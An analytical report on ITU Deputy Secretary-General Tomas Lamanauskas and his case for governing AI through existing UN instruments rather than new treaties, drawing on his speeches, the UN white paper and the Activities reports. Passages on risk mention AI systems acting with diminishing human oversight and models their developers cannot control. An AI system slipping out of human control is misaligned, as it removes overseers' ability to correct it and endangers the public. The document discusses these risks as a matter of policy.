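# Tomas Lamanauskas on the United Nations' role in coordinating AI governance

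## Who Lamanauskas is and how UN agencies coordinate

Tomas Lamanauskas, a Lithuanian telecommunications official, has been Deputy Secretary-General of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations (UN) specialized agency for digital technologies, since January 2023. He argues that the world should govern artificial intelligence largely through the rules and agencies the UN already has, because treaties take too long. Whether that could work depends on how well the UN's agencies coordinate. They have separate members, budgets and chiefs, and nobody has the power to make them act together. Lamanauskas has spent part of his term working on that problem as co-chair of the UN's working group on AI.

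### An agency older than the UN

Twenty states founded ITU in Paris in 1865 to set common rules for sending telegrams across borders. It became part of the UN in 1949, according to Alexander (2026) in *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling*. By then, its work had already expanded from the telegraph to radio and the telephone.

That work now falls into three sectors. The Radiocommunication Sector coordinates the use of radio frequencies and satellite orbits so that one country's transmitters do not interfere with another's. It works under the Radio Regulations, a binding treaty, and a 12-member board hears appeals and considers reports of harmful interference. In the Standardization Sector, ministries and companies agree on technical specifications that let equipment from different makers work together. These specifications are voluntary, and gain legal force only if a state writes them into its law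 or a buyer writes them into a contract. The Development Sector helps poorer countries build networks; about 26% of the world's people are still offline. ITU has no binding treaty for AI like the Radio Regulations. Its AI work consists of standards, training, events and advice, which states and companies can use or ignore.

ITU admits both states and organizations as members, which is unusual in the UN. *Tomas Lamanauskas*, a speaker's biography from the UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO), lists 194 member states and more than 1,000 companies, universities and other organizations. States join by acceding to a treaty, ITU's Constitution and Convention, and a state outside the UN first needs the approval of two thirds of the member states. Companies take part in the technical work of a sector, but only states vote in elections. Each state has one vote, which it loses if it falls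 behind on its dues. Every four years the states meet in a plenipotentiary conference, ITU's highest authority, to elect its leaders and set its plans. Between conferences, a Council of 48 states supervises the staff and finances.

Governments have also long argued at ITU over who should govern the internet. Russia and China wanted more control for governments, while the United States and its allies defended the existing arrangement, in which companies, engineers and civil society share decisions with states. Alexander thinks the American side has mostly won and the dispute is fading, but she was a party to it, having managed the US government's handover of its oversight of the internet's naming system. The history matters for AI because governments considering any proposal to give ITU or the wider UN a larger role in digital policy have already had a version of this argument.

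### From regulator to deputy

Lamanauskas studied law in Vilnius and later took master's degrees in telecommunications regulation, leadership and public administration, the last at Harvard. Before his election he worked in telecoms in both the public and private sectors. Techritory's *Tomas Lamanauskas*, a conference biography from 2022, lists posts as board member, chief executive and deputy director of national regulators in Europe, the Middle East and the Caribbean, and as a senior government adviser in the Pacific. Capacity's *Former Veon executive is ITU deputy secretary-general* (2022) reports that he directed public policy for Veon, a multinational mobile operator, for more than three years from January 2016. He had also run ITU's corporate strategy division and advised the agency on its response to COVID-19.

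Candidates for ITU's top posts need a government's backing, and Lithuania nominated Lamanauskas for Deputy Secretary-General. Houlin Zhao, then ITU's Secretary-General, forwarded the nomination to member states on 11 October 2021, nearly a year before the vote, in *Candidature au poste de Vice-Secrétaire général* (Zhao, 2021). ITU's conference in Bucharest elected Lamanauskas in a single round on 29 September 2022. He needed 89 votes and received 105, against 59 for Chaesub Lee of South Korea and 12 for Gisa Fuatai Purcell of Samoa (ITU, 2022). Earlier that day, the member states had elected Doreen Bogdan-Martin of the United States as Secretary-General by 139 votes to 25 over Rashid Ismailov, a former head of Veon's Russian subsidiary.

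AI was not prominent in his campaign. When ITU (2022) announced the result, it summarized his pledges as broad partnerships to extend connectivity, more ambition on cutting the industry's emissions, and results-based management throughout ITU. ChatGPT came out two months later. The member states had elected an experienced telecoms regulator and manager, and the AI part of the job grew afterwards.

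### What a deputy can and cannot decide

The deputy's powers are more limited than the title suggests. Under ITU's Constitution the deputy "shall be responsible to the Secretary-General", assists the Secretary-General and takes on specific tasks, which the treaty does not list. In Resolution 148, ITU's member states acknowledged that their basic texts do not list the deputy's functions and that the Secretary-General has overall management of the organization's resources. A proposal to the 2014 conference would have written the deputy's duties into the Constitution and Convention in general terms, but in 2022 the conference still left the matter to the Secretary-General. ITU's *Tasks and Functions of the Deputy Secretary-General* (2023) explains that the Secretary-General must draw up directives on what to delegate and submit them to the Council.

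According to a 2021 list of responsibilities, from when Lamanauskas's predecessor held the post, the deputy was solely responsible for chairing internal task forces that cut across ITU's three sectors and for efficiency measures such as digitisation. The deputy also approved internships and temporary hires of under six months, and signed off the appraisals of junior and mid-level staff. Several other departments stayed under the Secretary-General. The deputy stood in when the Secretary-General was away.

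Lamanauskas's portfolio has been wider than that list, at least according to his biographies. The UNIDO page, from 2025, begins with ITU's finances and operations, followed by a climate initiative for the digital industry and another to attract investment in digital infrastructure. It then turns to AI, where the main item is his co-chairmanship of the working group. A more recent biography, Techritory's *Tomas Lamanauskas*, also puts finances and operations first, and covers AI only with a mention of "emerging technologies". Officials' biographies usually come from their own offices, so the order probably reflects roughly how he divides his time.

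None of this lets him set policy on AI. ITU's members write its standards, its member states approve its budget, and the directors of its three sectors are elected. ITU points out that it has five elected heads, while other UN agencies have one. Bogdan-Martin can assign work to her deputy, but neither of them appointed the directors or can dismiss them for disagreeing. Part of the deputy's job, according to ITU's *Past and Present Senior Officials*, is therefore to get the radio, standards and development sectors to work closely together. A speech by Lamanauskas on AI commits ITU to very little, and the rest of the UN to nothing. He does have a platform, access to ministers and executives, and a seat at meetings where people from different organizations try to agree.

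### Why nobody can give the order

Only part of the UN works as a single organization under the Secretary-General, although from outside all of it looks that way, with departments for health, culture, telecoms and so on. The Secretary-General runs the UN Secretariat and appoints the heads of bodies such as the UN Development Programme, which the General Assembly created and could in principle abolish.

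Each specialized agency, by contrast, has its own treaty, member states, governing body and budget, and chooses its own head. These agencies include the World Health Organization (WHO), ITU, the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) and UNESCO, the agency for education, science and culture. The UN Charter, the treaty that set up the UN in 1945, ties them to the UN through negotiated agreements. It lets the UN's Economic and Social Council coordinate them through consultation and recommendations, and lets the General Assembly examine their administrative budgets and make recommendations to them. The Charter does not give the UN Secretary-General the power to order an agency such as WHO or ITU to start or drop a project.

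Because the agencies are separate, a state can belong to one and leave another. The United States announced in July 2025 that it would quit UNESCO at the end of 2026, and in November 2026 it was celebrating an American's re-election as head of ITU. A government will also usually send health officials to WHO and telecoms officials to ITU, and the two groups may never have consulted each other at home. Agencies depend to varying degrees on voluntary contributions, often from the same donors, so a fashionable subject such as AI gives each of them a reason to start its own project.

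Several UN agencies have a role when, for example, a health ministry wants to buy software that looks for tuberculosis in chest X-rays. WHO assesses whether such software is good enough to use on patients, and in 2021 it recommended the software for screening people aged 15 and over. The developer may seek patents in several countries at once through a filing system that WIPO runs. ITU's members work on technical standards for digital health, including how to exchange the data. UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in 2021, which covers health among other subjects and calls for human oversight and protection against discrimination.

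All four agencies could do their jobs well and still give the ministry conflicting advice. The ethical guidance favours openness about how a system works and what data went into it, but the developer may regard that information as trade secrets, whose protection is part of WIPO's field. No higher office can decide which consideration takes priority. ITU, WHO and WIPO did start a joint initiative on AI for health in 2023, but they did so voluntarily, and if one had declined, the other two could have done little more than object.

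The UN coordinates its agencies through a set of meetings. The heads of about thirty organizations, including the specialized agencies, meet in the Chief Executives Board (CEB), which the UN Secretary-General chairs as first among equals. Under the CEB, the High-level Committee on Programmes (HLCP), made up of senior officials from the same organizations, prepares common positions on subjects that cut across their mandates. Both bodies work by agreement. Because each organization's head answers to a different set of governments, one who dislikes a proposal can refuse to agree, or accept it and then do little.

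States wanted technical bodies that could keep allocating frequencies or tracking epidemics while diplomats elsewhere quarrelled, and a single chain of command would have exposed every agency to every political dispute at UN headquarters. Independence also keeps decisions near the people who understand the subject. But it means that coordination depends on consent. Agencies will share information, publish lists of their activities or sign joint statements of principles, because none of that requires them to give up anything they care about. Getting an agency to close a project that duplicates another's, or to hand over a subject it regards as its own, is far harder.

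AI affects nearly every agency's field, so in October 2020 the HLCP created the UN Inter-Agency Working Group on AI, led jointly by ITU and UNESCO, to bring together the interested UN bodies. Lamanauskas co-chaired it with Gabriela Ramos, who was then in charge of social and human sciences at UNESCO.

### The end of his term

Lamanauskas leaves office on 31 December 2026, according to ITU's dates. He could have run again, since ITU allows two four-year terms in the same post, but he did not. For the conference that opened in Doha in November 2026, ITU's *Elections* lists three candidates for Deputy Secretary-General: Carlos Baigorri of Brazil, Stephen Bereaux of the Bahamas and Adel Darwish of Bahrain. An earlier version included Bosun Tijani of Nigeria but not Darwish. Lamanauskas is not listed for any post in either version, and the list gives no reason. Lithuania did nominate someone in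 2026 for a seat on the Radio Regulations Board.

The contest was much closer than the one he had won. TeleSemana's *Adel Darwish es elegido secretario general adjunto de la UIT* (2026) reports that Darwish took the post on 13 November with 90 of the 177 votes cast, one more than a bare majority. Citing the Brazilian outlet Teletime, it reports that Baigorri received 56 votes and Darwish 54 in the first two ballots. Some of Baigorri's supporters then moved to the candidate from the Bahamas. Baigorri fell to 51 and dropped out, while Darwish, still on 54, went through to the final round.

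Darwish has directed ITU's regional office for the Arab states since 2020 and previously worked in government and the private sector. ITU expects its new leadership to start on 1 January 2027. Bogdan-Martin, whom member states re-elected the day before they elected Darwish, remains Secretary-General and will decide what her new deputy does. ITU's basic texts do not assign AI to the deputy's post, so she can pass Lamanauskas's AI work to Darwish, give it to someone else or keep it herself.

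## The argument in his speeches: use existing UN rules instead of waiting for a treaty

Lamanauskas made his case most fully in two speeches in 2024. On 29 May he closed the first AI Governance Day in Geneva, part of AI for Good, the summit on uses of AI that ITU has run since 2017. Gabriela Ramos of UNESCO, his co-chair on the working group, was on stage with him. On 19 June he gave a keynote in Vilnius at EuroDIG, an annual European forum on internet policy. Both transcripts are machine-made and garbled in places, but his argument is easy to follow.

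### From speed to "pragmatic" governance

Lamanauskas starts from the claim that technology moves faster than regulation. In Geneva, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *From principles to implementation* (2024), he said that if people wait for treaties, or sometimes even for ordinary legislation, "technology will always overtake us". In Vilnius he borrowed the point from António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, who had told ITU's Council a week earlier that innovation was outpacing the capacity to regulate it.

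He then argues that the UN already has rules to work with. The working group had just finished a white paper listing more than 50 instruments, about half of which deal directly with AI and the rest with related subjects such as data and cybersecurity. In the EuroDIG keynote he named three: UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, the World Health Organization's advice on AI in health, and recommendations on criminal justice from a UN crime research institute.

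Those examples fit the way he wants to divide the work. General ("horizontal") frameworks, such as UNESCO's, set principles for every use of AI, and experts in health, farming, transport or disaster management govern AI in their own fields. This is attractive for software that reads chest X-rays, for example, because medical device regulators already know the harm a missed case of tuberculosis can do, which a new AI agency would have to learn, and many of them can keep a bad product off the market.

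Lamanauskas therefore called for "pragmatic" governance in both speeches. In Vilnius, he said the slowness of international law "only underscores the need to leverage existing instruments and governance structures", including the UN's. He did not tell states to stop negotiating. His remark about waiting for treaties may have reflected his own view more than ITU's, since the agency's summary of the Geneva session in *AI Governance Day* mentions the need for governance to keep pace with technology but not the treaties.

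Lamanauskas has good evidence that treaties are slow. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under a UN arms convention since 2014, and in 2023 Guterres asked them to agree on a binding instrument by 2026. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he was still asking them to open negotiations on 24 November 2026.

But if technology overtakes whatever lawmakers write, that is also a problem for the existing rules he wants to use, because technology has had longer to overtake them. UNESCO's member states adopted their Recommendation a year before ChatGPT came out. Principles like human oversight and non-discrimination can still apply because they do not depend on how a system works, but instructions for testing a powerful model before release would probably be out of date. The speed of technology is therefore a reason to keep principles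 stable and revise the details often, which is not quite the same as relying on the UN's existing instruments.

### The countries outside the room

Lamanauskas also argues that the UN is the only place where every country can take part. Many other efforts existed by mid-2024, and he listed the European Union's AI Act, an American executive order, the G7's Hiroshima process, a series of AI safety summits and Chinese regulation. The Geneva meeting drew some 70 ministers, regulators and other senior policymakers, along with people from industry, academia and the UN. More than half of the participants came from developing countries. In Vilnius, he said that a minister from Bangladesh "spoke for many" in noting their absence from the other processes.

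That is one minister's view, and "many" is Lamanauskas's own impression. Better evidence came three months later from the High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of outside experts whom Guterres had convened in 2023. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, looked at seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries were party to all of them, and 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, were party to none.

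Being left out of the talks is one part of what he calls the "AI divide". He means the risk that whole countries miss the AI revolution, and in Vilnius he described several layers of it:

- About 2.6 billion people were offline, including some two thirds of the population of the least developed countries.
- Data centres and cloud computing are scarcest in the low- and middle-income countries where most of those people live.
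- By some estimates, three countries account for around half of AI patents.
- Some countries supply chips, models and engineers with doctorates, while others supply raw materials and people to label data.

On policy, the last layer, Lamanauskas cited an ITU survey of its member states in which 85% had no regulatory framework for AI and more than half of the respondents had no AI strategy. In Geneva he had said that ITU sent the survey to 193 countries, but he did not say in either speech how many replied, so the 85% may describe only those that did.

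He had been making the connectivity point since at least 2023, when he said in an interview at that year's summit that 2.7 billion people were offline. Alexandra Bustos Iliescu, who wrote up the interview for ITU in *2.7 billion people are still not even online*, adds that the number matters for safety as well as fairness, because people without access miss the benefits of AI and lack the means to protect themselves from its risks.

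The survey strongly supports a forum that includes everyone, but it raises a problem for relying on existing UN rules, because most of those rules are advice that somebody else has to enforce. In a podcast interview at a later AI for Good summit, probably in 2025, Lamanauskas said that enforcement mostly falls to national governments and that ITU helps them do it, according to Mukherjee's report in The American Bazaar. If 85% of governments have no AI regulation, the advice often reaches a country where no one is responsible for applying it. General laws on product safety, liability or privacy can fill some of the gap, but the countries without AI rules are often also short of inspectors and technical staff.

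### Which risks get his attention

In Vilnius, he began his list of risks with disinformation and deepfakes, in a year when about half the world's population was going to the polls. He then cited a study that found gender bias in about 45% of AI systems. He gave military use one sentence and said little more about existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently take away its control over its own future. He mentioned the Terminator and said people were still debating whether such fears were real. He then turned to the benefits, including an estimated $4.4 trillion that generative AI could add to the world economy and help in meeting 70% of the targets under the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.

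The environment took up far more of the speech. The tech sector produces at least 1.7% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, he said, and AI's share is growing. Training one model uses more electricity than 100 American homes do in a year, and ten prompts can use half a litre of water. But AI might also help cut global emissions by 5 to 10% by 2030. The transcript's figure for data centres, twice Japan's energy use within two years, looks wrong. The International Energy Agency forecast at the time that their electricity use could double, to roughly Japan's level.

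As a senior official who answers to nearly every government, Lamanauskas has good reason not to take sides on whether AI could end humanity, especially in 2024. But his choice of risks affects how convincing the rest of his argument is. Biased hiring software and bad diagnoses occur within particular fields, where experts can notice and correct them. No single ministry is responsible for a general-purpose model that helps someone design a pathogen, or that its developers cannot control, and there may be no chance to correct the mistake.

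Dean, a panellist at an event in February 2026, argued that governments should presume existing law is enough until someone shows otherwise, according to the summary in Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion Inclusion Innovation & the Future of AI* (2026). This is close to Lamanauskas's position. Dean made an exception for unlikely events that would do enormous damage, where he wanted governments to act in advance.

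A 2024 speech that gave that kind of risk a sentence or two would look seriously incomplete today, because the UN's own advisers are now warning about it. In June 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 40 experts who assess the evidence for governments, warned of "catastrophic harm" from AI acting by itself or being misused by malicious people, according to UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'*. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, said the world lacks the right governance tools, national or international, in Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026).

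### From too slow to out of reach

In 2025 Lamanauskas mostly repeated the earlier themes, with more emphasis on action. Opening that year's governance meeting in Geneva on 10 July, he said that technical standards help regulation stay flexible, and that the meeting should complement other international processes. Digital Watch's *Opening address of the co-chairs of the AI Governance Dialogue* (2025) reports that 76% of the more than 9,000 people there came from developing countries. These figures show interest but are little evidence of whether attendees had any influence on the rules. That evening Lamanauskas spoke of a "huge hunger" for inclusive governance and said that dialogue now had to lead to action, according to Digital Watch's *Closing remarks* (2025).

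By July 2026 Lamanauskas's reasoning had changed. Two years earlier he had objected that treaties take too long. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) paraphrases him as saying on a panel in Geneva that truly binding global frameworks were essentially unachievable in the current political climate. A slow treaty is still worth starting, but negotiating one may be a waste of time if politics rules it out.

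Others at the summit were nearly as pessimistic about a treaty. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the UN General Assembly, said that agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible". Anja Kaspersen of the engineering association IEEE thought a treaty would be difficult to get before the next UN dialogue in 2027. Neither the American nor the Chinese government had a seat on the new commission of leaders and executives that the UN launched that week. In September President Trump had leading AI executives sign an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation, as The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports.

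Lamanauskas said on the panel that what remains is "national frameworks applied globally", together with company policies that apply to users wherever they live. That description of the present is hard to dispute, and it is close to what the minister from Bangladesh was complaining about. The EU, the US, China and a few companies write the rules that everyone else lives under. A universal forum lets the other countries comment, but they have little means of changing the outcome if no binding agreement is possible.

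In Mukherjee's article, Lamanauskas more hopefully compares the different approaches of the EU, the United States and China to GSM and CDMA, rival mobile phone standards that eventually converged. That took until the fourth generation of networks, around 2010, nearly two decades after the first GSM calls. Phone companies also had a commercial reason to converge, because customers wanted handsets that worked abroad and manufacturers wanted bigger markets. AI developers do not always have such a reason to want common safety rules, and some may prefer countries that require the least testing.

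### What the existing rules do not reach

Most UN instruments on AI are soft law: recommendations, principles and standards that states and companies are not legally bound to follow. An important exception is international human rights law. According to the UN transcript, a speaker at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026 pointed out that this law is binding and already covers discrimination, personal data and access to justice. It applies whether or not the text mentions AI. But human rights treaties bind states, so they reach a company only through its government, which has to pass and enforce laws.

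This matters most for the handful of companies that build the strongest models. Few UN instruments were written with them in mind. WHO can advise a hospital on what to require of a diagnostic tool, and a transport body can set requirements for a driverless car. Neither is responsible for deciding whether a general-purpose model is safe to release, though the same model may end up in both the hospital and the car.

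The other quick measures on Lamanauskas's list are easier for a government to reverse than a treaty. The American executive order he cited in both speeches required developers of the largest models to give the government their safety test results. Trump revoked it in January 2025, seven months after the Vilnius speech. A government can leave a treaty too, but usually with more notice and greater diplomatic consequences.

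The Advisory Body's report is the most direct challenge to this argument, since its members had seen the evidence for it. The working group shared a preliminary version of its white paper with them and later submitted the approved text, according to a timeline in UNCTAD's *UN System White Paper on AI Governance*. Even with that inventory, the experts found gaps in representation, coordination and implementation. They proposed several new arrangements, including a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, a fund for poorer countries and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. They thought states might need an international AI agency with powers to inspect and enforce if the risks became more serious and more concentrated, but they did not propose one.

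The General Assembly acted on two of the ideas within a year, setting up the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue in August 2025. In the United Nations' *Secretary-General Welcomes General Assembly Decision to Establish New Mechanisms*, Guterres called the decision a significant step forward. Lamanauskas tends to contrast existing instruments with treaties that take years. These two bodies were a third option, because states can create new institutions by resolution, without a treaty for parliaments to ratify. The bodies have no power over companies, but they took less time to set up than many standards take to develop.

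### One treaty that got done

In Vilnius, with Council of Europe Secretary General Marija Pejčinović Burić in the audience, Lamanauskas made one exception to his claim that international law is slow. The Council, a human rights organization of 46 states that is separate from the EU, had adopted a Framework Convention on AI on 17 May 2024 after about two years of negotiations. The United States, Japan and nine other non-member states took part in the talks.

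This shows that a binding agreement on AI is possible, but not that 193 states could reach one. Lamanauskas had said that the slowness applied above all to laws covering the whole world, so his argument allows for a faster treaty among a smaller group. The convention's drafters also limited what it covers in order to reach agreement. Its obligations apply fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them, but national security is exempt. Each state chooses how to deal with the risks from the rest of the private sector, so a state that chooses to do little could leave the companies with the strongest models largely outside the convention.

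Thomas Schneider, the Swiss diplomat who chaired the negotiations, does not think the convention is enough on its own. According to the summary in Digital Watch's *Building Trusted AI at Scale Cities Startups & Digital Sovereignty*, he describes it as a framework of principles that will need many more norms for particular sectors, and he expects AI to require thousands, some binding and some not. Lamanauskas could agree, since even with a treaty, somebody has to work out what it means for an X-ray program or a tractor.

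### Guterres sets a deadline

On 23 November 2026, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres asked member states to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight. He also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). According to an AFP report in The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), countries could begin by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements.

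Guterres and Lamanauskas both start from the premise that the ability to govern AI must develop as fast as AI does. Lamanauskas quoted Guterres on this in 2024, and Guterres repeated it in Barbados. Lamanauskas concludes that the world should use the institutions it has, but Guterres doubts that they are suited to the task. L'Orient Today's *UN chief urges global AI governance* reports that in July he had said existing institutions "were built to govern machines that follow commands", whereas AI systems now write code and act online with less and less human oversight.

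Lamanauskas and Guterres differ less on method than on what the rules should cover. Guterres asked for a "framework", which need not be a treaty, and told the Security Council the next day to build cooperation through the Global Dialogue and the Scientific Panel. He wants common baselines for the most advanced systems, common ways to evaluate and verify their risks, and accountability for the companies that make them. The sector-by-sector approach has no obvious place for any of these.

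Guterres compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, where, he said, the public came to trust the technology because someone held its makers to account. The comparison supports both men, because specialist bodies do much of that work, as Lamanauskas would wish, but in aviation and nuclear energy they rely on treaties to do it. The institutions that Lamanauskas wants to build on exist because governments once went through the slow process of negotiating treaties. ITU began with a telegraph treaty, and its strongest powers, over radio frequencies, come from another.

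A one-year deadline may not be realistic. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), so his successor will have to pursue the deadline, and no state has to meet it. Political interest has grown, with 135 leaders raising concerns about AI at the 2026 General Assembly, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). But persuading leaders to accept inspections is much harder than getting them to mention AI.

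Lamanauskas has a good reply to most of these objections. Using existing rules now does not rule out new ones later. A health ministry choosing software this year cannot wait for a global framework, and what it learns could improve that framework. There is precedent for this sequence. The UN adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 as a statement without legal force, and many of its principles later became binding through two treaties that states agreed in 1966 and that took effect only in 1976.

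Twenty-eight years would be a very long time in AI, and governments that dislike binding rules can point to a long list of soft ones as proof that they don't need to do more. The reply would be stronger with a test for when soft rules are no longer enough. The Advisory Body offered a rough one, whether the risks are becoming more serious and more concentrated, but Lamanauskas did not offer one in either of his 2024 speeches.

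## The UN's lists of its own AI rules and projects

Lamanauskas cites two sources as proof that the UN is already governing and using AI: the working group's white paper, which lists more than 50 instruments, and ITU's series of Activities reports, which lists UN projects involving AI. The UN's organizations describe their own work in both, so neither is independent evidence. They are still the fullest record of what those organizations do about AI, and their details are more informative than the totals he quotes.

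### How the working group wrote the white paper

In October 2023 the HLCP and its counterpart for management asked the working group which of the UN's existing institutions and rules could help to govern AI. The group surveyed UN organizations, interviewed ten of them for 45 to 60 minutes each, and read recent proposals for new international AI bodies. The advance version of the UN Chief Executives Board's *United Nations System White Paper on AI Governance* (2024) reports that 57 organizations received the survey and 44 answered. An ITU slide deck muddles these figures, saying that 57 organizations participated and 44 were surveyed. The final version of the paper, which the UN Chief Executives Board (2024) published that November, reports 45 replies. The HLCP had approved the text earlier in the year, and the CEB endorsed it in May.

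The organizations themselves nominated the instruments, and the working group did not try to judge their quality. The list therefore shows what each organization considers relevant to AI.

The survey also asked which AI risks the UN should tackle first. Most respondents put biased data, discrimination and the digital divide in their top three, followed by disinformation, deployment without adequate safeguards, and cybersecurity. Lamanauskas emphasized much the same risks in Vilnius. The group's only comment on existential risk was that the UN needed to discuss further whether it could play a role.

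### Lessons from aviation and nuclear energy

The group's white paper divides AI governance into several functions and identifies existing bodies that perform each one. The main example for scientific assessment is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The group studied norm-setting at ITU and at the International Labour Organization, where unions and employers negotiate alongside governments. It used CERN, the European physics laboratory, as an example of how countries can share the cost of expensive research. The group concluded that no single model would suit AI and that a network of agencies should share the work.

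Its most useful analysis covers enforcement. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets safety standards, which states must follow unless they notify it of differences, and audits how well they comply. ICAO cannot punish anyone, but the American aviation authorities can bar flights from a country that falls short, so governments and airlines take the standards seriously. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites under binding agreements and can report violations to the Security Council.

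The working group doubted that these models would transfer easily to AI. An aircraft may not fly until it meets the safety criteria, whereas developers were releasing new AI models at a record rate while governments still disagreed about what counts as safe. Some AI models are also open source, so no inspector can keep track of every copy. The group still saw a case for globally coordinated minimum safety standards and certification, especially for high-risk systems. No instrument on the group's own list provides such a scheme, so creating one would go well beyond using what exists.

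### Counting the instruments

"More than 50" turns out to be an understatement. The annex to the final version has 72 entries, which the UN Chief Executives Board sorts by how closely they relate to AI and whether they are legally binding. Adding up its marks gives these totals:

| Type of instrument | Binding | Not binding | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| On AI itself | 0 | 19 | 19 |
| On a related subject, such as data or copyright | 5 | 18 | 23 |
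| On another subject, but applicable to AI | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| All entries | 25 | 47 | 72 |

By this count, about a quarter of the instruments deal directly with AI, whereas Lamanauskas put the share at half. He spoke months before the final version came out and may have used a different tally. The share also depends on what counts as one instrument. A single entry covers more than 100 ITU standards on AI, and counting those separately would raise the share to well over half.

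The zero in the first row is a bigger problem for his argument, because it means that every instrument on the list that deals with AI itself is voluntary. The binding ones are general instruments that somebody would have to apply to AI. Even the figure of 25 is too high, since it includes the Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction, a voluntary agreement that states adopted in 2015.

Many entries are not rules. They include an index of AI in Latin America, a regional trade report, a website on children's data and a UNIDO publication on lean manufacturing. A government looking for rules on AI would have to filter these out.

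### Whom three of them bind

UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI is the broadest instrument on the list. It does not legally bind the 193 states that adopted it, though UNESCO expects them to report every four years on what they have done. Its main practical tool is a "readiness assessment", in which ministers, companies, academics and civil society look for gaps in a country's laws, skills and infrastructure. When the white paper appeared, UNESCO was testing the assessment in a first group of 50 countries, and Chile's had recommended updating the country's data protection and cybersecurity laws. The assessments can influence policy, but only where governments ask for them. The United States, where most of the leading AI developers are based, was not a member of UNESCO when the other states adopted the Recommendation.

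WHO's *Regulatory Considerations on Artificial Intelligence for Health* gives regulators and developers non-binding advice, which a national regulator can enforce by making it a condition of approval. The white paper points to vaccines as a model. WHO checks vaccines against international standards and inspects sites. It has no legal power to enforce its findings, but many countries' laws treat the standards as a minimum. UN agencies also rely on these checks when they buy vaccines in bulk, so a manufacturer that fails them loses sales. Nothing on the list gives a maker of X-ray software a comparable reason to comply.

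The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights does bind the states that have ratified it. It protects privacy, free expression and fair trials, so it could apply to police use of facial recognition. A committee of independent experts reviews each state's reports and can hear complaints from individuals who have exhausted the courts at home, provided their government accepts the procedure. The committee can find a violation but cannot compel a government to remedy it. Individuals cannot bring complaints against China or the United States, the two countries with the most advanced AI developers. China signed the covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it, and the United States ratified it in 1992 without accepting individual complaints.

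In its annex on risks, the working group warned that principles were multiplying without effective enforcement or ways to obtain redress. It acknowledged that enforcement depends on each government's legal capacity, resources and willingness. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI similarly observed in *Governing AI for Humanity* that governments, companies and organizations worldwide had adopted hundreds of guides and principles, none of them truly global and comprehensive.

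### Fifteen recommendations and no cuts

The white paper makes six general recommendations and nine specific ones for the UN. One of the general recommendations is close to Lamanauskas's own argument and calls for a "pragmatic approach" that builds on current UN initiatives, partly because new international law is slow to make. Since he co-chaired the group, its agreement with him adds little support to his argument, although it does show that other agencies were willing to agree to it.

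The group recommended that the UN present its instruments to governments as a single "toolbox", with guidance on how existing law applies to AI. It also wanted agencies to connect their separate AI observatories, set rules for their own use of AI, and offer "sandboxes" where people could develop and test methods of assessing risk. Other recommendations concern forecasting, expert networks, and investment in skills and computing.

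Perhaps the most important step is to hire people who understand AI in detail, which is difficult when companies pay far more. More than a year later, Singh (2025) still found a widespread lack of in-house AI expertise across UN agencies in a report published by the Geneva Graduate Institute. Singh also describes growing "coordination fatigue" from overlapping mandates and fragmented initiatives.

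The white paper does little to reduce that overlap. It suggests building on "the more impactful initiatives" without naming them, and it does not ask any agency to close a project or transfer one to another agency. More than 40 organizations belonged to the working group, and each had an interest in keeping its own entries.

### What goes into the Activities reports

ITU has compiled the Activities reports since 2018. Each UN body writes its own chapter, and ITU edits them into a common format. Every chapter in ITU's *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI) 2023* (2024) describes the body's AI activities, and nearly all then list the related Sustainable Development Goals (the UN's targets for 2030) and some links. ITU added a short statistical analysis of subjects, partners, outputs and status. Seven bodies sent no update that year, so ITU reprinted their old chapters. ITU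 does not present the report as a complete inventory.

The projects include mapping groundwater with satellite data, chatbots, searchable dashboards and published studies. Even the UN staff pension fund has a chapter. The format has no standard heading for budgets or results, and ITU kept the same headings in the 2024 edition.

ITU now also runs an online directory, the *UN AI Resource Hub*, where visitors can look up activities by country and organization. One sample entry describes a training scheme that pairs AI experts with people working in developing countries. It lists Sri Lanka and Peru and classes the activity as a workshop and fellowship. The entry is labelled FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, but its description credits ITU's standardization staff. This could be a joint project or a labelling error, and anyone counting projects by agency would need to know which.

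### From 406 projects to 729

The 2023 edition came out on 29 May 2024, the day of the AI governance meeting in Geneva where Lamanauskas spoke. He said the edition was 45% larger than the previous one. Bogdan-Martin said the same day that the number of projects had "almost doubled since last year", according to the machine-made transcript in Digital Watch's *Leveraging the UN system to advance global AI Governance efforts* (2024).

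Lamanauskas was right, as the 2023 edition reports increases of 45% in projects and 18% in participating bodies. Those increases imply about 281 projects from 40 bodies in 2022, which is consistent with the white paper's figure of "nearly 300" for that year. Bogdan-Martin's remark fits a comparison with an older edition better. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Activities on Artificial Intelligence* describes an edition, probably from 2021, with 226 projects from 40 bodies. The 2023 total is about 80% higher, so she may have compared it with the wrong year.

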